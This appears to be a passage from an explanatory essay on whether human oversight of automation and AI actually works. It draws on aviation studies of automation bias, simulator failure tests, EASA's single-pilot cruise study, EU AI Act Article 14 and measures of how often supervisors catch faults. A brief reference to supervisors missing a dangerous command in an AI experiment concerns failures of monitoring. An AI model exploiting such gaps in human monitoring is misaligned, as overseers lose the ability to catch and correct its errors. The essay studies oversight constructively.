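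In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 per cent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid next missed a fault, 22 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second overlooked it. The first group had apparently learned from one real miss what the second had learned in training. The training is still valuable because it lets supervisors experience their first miss in a simulator instead of in service.

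What the students learned did little to protect them from wrong diagnoses. When the aid later gave one, 74 per cent followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did no extra checking while the aid was silent. Trainers may therefore have to demonstrate each kind of failure separately. Checking is not always enough, since a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings needed to disprove it.

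The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. People may still benefit from experiencing failures, because practice with a reliable aid mostly confirms that it is reliable. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found that an aid's failures affected people more than good experiences with it did. But Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the day of the training, so their result does not show how long the benefit lasts. The benefit also takes attention, since students who had experienced misses requested about a third more information while the aid was silent.

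### Practising the right skills

A supervisor who takes over also has to do the job without the machine. A 1971 study found that pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of where they were. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found a similar split among working airline pilots. When 16 of them navigated without the flight management computer, only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error.

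The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally announce it. The results separate the steps of oversight unusually well:

| What failed | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot's altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| The pilot's heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
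| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered a stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed the problem, but many did not check the working altimeter or heading indicator elsewhere in the cockpit. All five who failed to check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 14 of the 16 pilots responded to the first stall warning by lowering the nose, but only five added power. Half triggered at least four stall warnings.

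These results suggest that more hand-flying would address only part of the problem. Casner and colleagues still recommend some practice with all the automation off, including the flight director, because following its guidance bars probably does not keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised this way. The researchers think pilots could also practise navigation and diagnosis more often, perhaps on computer-based simulators.

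The content of the practice seems to matter as much as the amount. Pilots who said their airline's training had included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better in these tests. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. At the forum Rosenkrans reports, Woods called for practice in non-routine situations where one problem sets off others. In a small simulator study, *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who had trained on varied, unpredictable problems coped better with a new problem than pilots whose training followed a fixed order. Varied training takes more simulator time and instructor preparation.

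### Monitoring procedures and a second person

Flight crews also use procedures to make monitoring an active task. The pilot states what the aircraft should do before entering an instruction, then checks whether it does. At Cali, a pilot who had predicted that the aircraft would continue roughly straight ahead would have had a reason to stop the turn towards Bogotá as soon as it began.

This only works if the pilot can correctly predict what the automation will do. The pilots Olson and Sarter studied often could not predict how it would carry out a clearance, and a procedure does not supply that knowledge. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ATM Automation* (2016) notes a similar gap in air traffic management, where training may cover how to operate the technology but not how to understand it.

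Procedures can also keep other duties away from critical moments. The pilots in Casner and Schooler's study missed far more callouts when they were busy, so postponing paperwork until the aircraft has levelled off should help. Casner and colleagues suggest more active monitoring, but question whether people can become much better at watching automation that seldom fails.

A second person adds less protection than they would if two people missed errors independently. When two pilots each miss a quarter of errors, both will miss about 6 per cent if their misses are independent, but 20 per cent if the second pilot misses four-fifths of the errors that the first missed. Chen and Howe cite research on visual searches in which people tended to miss the same targets, although Becker and colleagues note that studies disagree about how much double reading helps with rare targets.

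Two people are more likely to make the same mistake if they share the same information and the same distractions, such as the landing checklist on Turkish Airlines 1951. A second person should catch more errors if they have a different job and different evidence. For example, one pilot can watch the airspeed while the other reads the checklist, or one person can test a coding agent's program while another reviews the code. This adds a second salary, and the second person must spend some of their time keeping up with what the first is doing.

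## How can anyone show that human oversight works?

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, an organisation that gives its supervisors a screen and a stop button still has to show that people using them in realistic conditions prevent harm that would otherwise have happened. If it then adds a better display, new training or a second colleague, it has to find out whether supervisors prevent more harm as a result.

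### What to measure

The most obvious measure is the share of faults that supervisors catch in time. The total has to include faults that nobody noticed, which incident reports usually leave out. A second measure is how often supervisors intervene needlessly. The two combine into an estimate of the harm averted over a period:

harm averted = (faults × share caught in time × loss per fault) − (needless interventions × harm from each)

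Suppose a system makes two dangerous errors in 1,000 hours, each doing 100 units of harm if nobody stops it, and each needless intervention does one unit of harm. Supervisors who catch 80 per cent of the errors and intervene needlessly 30 times prevent a net 130 units of harm. Supervisors who catch 95 per cent but intervene needlessly 100 times prevent a net 90 units.

This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the system would make as many errors without a supervisor. Boeing left the radio altimeter fault in place partly because it expected pilots to intervene. If a company repairs fewer faults because somebody is watching, supervisors get credit for averting harm that better engineering would have prevented.

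Gaube and colleagues also describe a more demanding standard, "synergy", in which a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. In Skitka's flight simulation, students with the automated aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events. The aid's recommendations were right for 88, so on average the students did almost no better than the aid would have alone. Comparing them only with unaided students would not have shown this.

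### Why rare failures need large samples

In a simulator, experimenters can introduce a fault without warning and record when the pilot notices it and acts. They can also run the same fault with no intervention to see how much harm it causes. But a pilot who has seen one planted fault will expect another, so each pilot can be truly surprised only once or twice. The sample size therefore depends mainly on the number of pilots.

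If supervisors catch all of *n* independent faults, the true miss rate could still, with 95 per cent confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 / *n*

To show that supervisors miss fewer than 1 per cent of faults, researchers need to see them catch 299 faults in a row. To show that they miss fewer than one in 1,000, the standard that Sherry and Bashatah proposed for late responses, researchers need to see 2,995 caught in a row.

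Field data come from real conditions but contain few serious events. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from the 1980s on pilots who became incapacitated in flight. In all 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 cases led to 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. This is good evidence that a second pilot helps, although the two kinds of flight differed in other ways. Even 51 recoveries out of 51 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.7 per cent.

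If a pilot became completely incapacitated once in a million flight hours, researchers would need about 300 million flight hours to observe 299 cases. Subtle incapacitation is much more common. In a survey that Rutten and colleagues used, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, though that figure probably includes severe tiredness. At that rate, 299 cases would take only about 150,000 hours. But pilots could report only the cases they noticed, so the survey cannot show how many they missed.

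### EASA's study of flying with one pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during part of the cruise on long flights while the other supervises the automated aircraft alone. EASA commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as keeping both pilots in the cockpit. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the results.

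The researchers started from a description of how two pilots handle a flight together. They then went through 25 scenarios, from a routine call to air traffic control to an engine failure, and asked what would change if one pilot were resting. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, the pilot survey and two simulator experiments. The experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator examined fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. The one in an A350 simulator examined how lone pilots dealt with normal flight, system failures and a medical emergency in the cabin. The single-pilot period in these experiments was designed to last 150 minutes, while current European guidance lets a pilot nap in the cockpit for at most 45 minutes.

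| Hazard | Evidence | Unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lost cross-checks | A lone pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, which the crew corrected only after the other pilot returned | No substitute for a colleague's checks across all tasks |
| Sleepiness | 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep | Cabin crew could look in, but not constantly |
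| Grogginess after waking | Earlier research found effects lasting up to 35 minutes | In an emergency, pilots are unlikely to stay out of decisions for a fixed recovery time |
| Incapacitation | In a 1971 simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation | No available instrument detects every form of it |
| Loss of cabin pressure | At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness | A sleeping pilot may not wake and put on a mask in time |

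More reassuringly, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a single-pilot period. But few pilots took part. The resting pilot was also already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test a fire that starts while one pilot is asleep.

A small trial that finds no difference between two arrangements is also weak evidence that they are equally safe. Suppose 20 crews try each arrangement, and 18 in each group catch the fault. The observed difference is zero, but the true difference could plausibly be almost 19 percentage points in either direction. If the true success rate were 90 per cent in both arrangements, researchers would need about 450 crews in each to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a drop of more than five percentage points.

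Rutten and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA adds that this conclusion uses the current cockpit design as its reference and holds "within the limits of the research".

The conclusion is a good reason to keep two pilots in the cockpit for now, because anyone who wants to remove a safeguard with a good record should have to show that the replacement works. It does not show that flying with one pilot during cruise is unsafe. The study did not estimate an accident rate, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so they could not judge how well those systems would work.

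EASA now plans to concentrate on new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. This is a safer way to collect data, because a second pilot can catch what the technology misses. But these flights will not fully show how the technology performs with one tired pilot.

### What European rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, whose text appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human oversight*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, but the article sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch.

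The person must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much, since a warning alone did little to protect the students in Bahner and colleagues' study.

The word "effectively" could be read more strictly. The Act's article on risk management also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and these tests could cover oversight. But it does not specify how to measure how well people catch errors, and Gaube and colleagues note that compliance with oversight requirements is hard to test.

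As of late 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. In July the European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

Aircraft come under separate rules even after those dates. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, so Article 14 will affect cockpits only indirectly.

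EASA responded to the Act in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to adapt the specifications to each part of aviation.

In a September 2026 summary of its approach, EASA calls for evidence that an AI system performs its function safely and reliably in its declared conditions. It also calls for a "clear and workable human role", including training, alerts, override and recovery, and suggests that regulators ask whether that role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A regulator could require simulator trials to answer that question, but the summary does not specify them or set a success rate.

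The same summary suggests that some AI tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A regulator that accepted a person's review as that verification would be relying on the reviewer to catch the tool's errors, so it would need evidence that reviewers catch them.

### Oversight in three layers

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework after a 2025 research seminar. They divide oversight into a real-time layer, which deals with individual outputs, a systemic layer, which looks for patterns and changes the system, and a compliance layer, which enforces regulations and contracts. One of their examples is air traffic control with AI that predicts aircraft paths and recommends ways to avoid conflicts:

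| Layer | People | What they examine | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Predictions and alerts, compared with radar and other information | Reject or change a recommendation, or disable a function |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, engineers and developers | Logs, error patterns and replays of incidents | Retrain or redesign the system |
| Compliance | Compliance officers and auditors | Safety reports and audit findings | Demand evidence, order corrections or suspend the system |

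A controller who rejects a bad prediction may prevent a conflict, but the cause of the error remains until someone in the systemic layer notices the pattern and fixes the cause. That cannot happen if errors go unreported, as they did at Turkish Airlines before the Amsterdam crash.

In the example, the main measure of success is the number and severity of safety incidents. A low count could mean that controllers catch the AI's errors, that the AI makes few errors, or that nothing has yet gone badly wrong. The example also includes logs of AI errors that caused no incident. An organisation could use these logs to calculate how many errors controllers caught in time, and could plant test errors in a simulator to estimate how many errors go unlogged.

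Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to four fields. In hiring, it showed that two people with oversight duties might each leave a problem to the other. This suggests that filling in the template helps organisations find gaps in their oversight, but the researchers did not test whether it reduces harm.

### Who takes the blame when oversight fails

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that such policies assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. An agency can then adopt a faulty algorithm and avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the official who reviews its decisions. Elish (2019) calls someone in this official's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

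Gaube and colleagues cite both and acknowledge the danger. They reply that organisations should define each person's role and evaluate whether the oversight works. They also hold that supervisors can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise the need and have enough control to act on it.

Green's own remedy is similar, since it would require agencies to support any proposed human oversight with evidence before they adopt an algorithm. The practical disagreement is therefore about what an agency should do without that evidence. Green thinks it should not adopt the algorithm, but a rule that requires only the capability for oversight would let it.

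Measuring how often people catch a fault would also make blame fairer. When most trained people would make the same mistake, as with the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, the mistake is much stronger evidence of a problem with the arrangement than with the individual. If 99 in 100 would have caught the fault, there is more reason to examine what that person did.

Making pilots formally accountable had no significant effect in Mosier's experiment, so blaming supervisors may not make them more careful. Responsibility can also be shared, as it was when the Turkish Airlines crew continued an unstable approach and Boeing had not told pilots how the altimeter fault worked.
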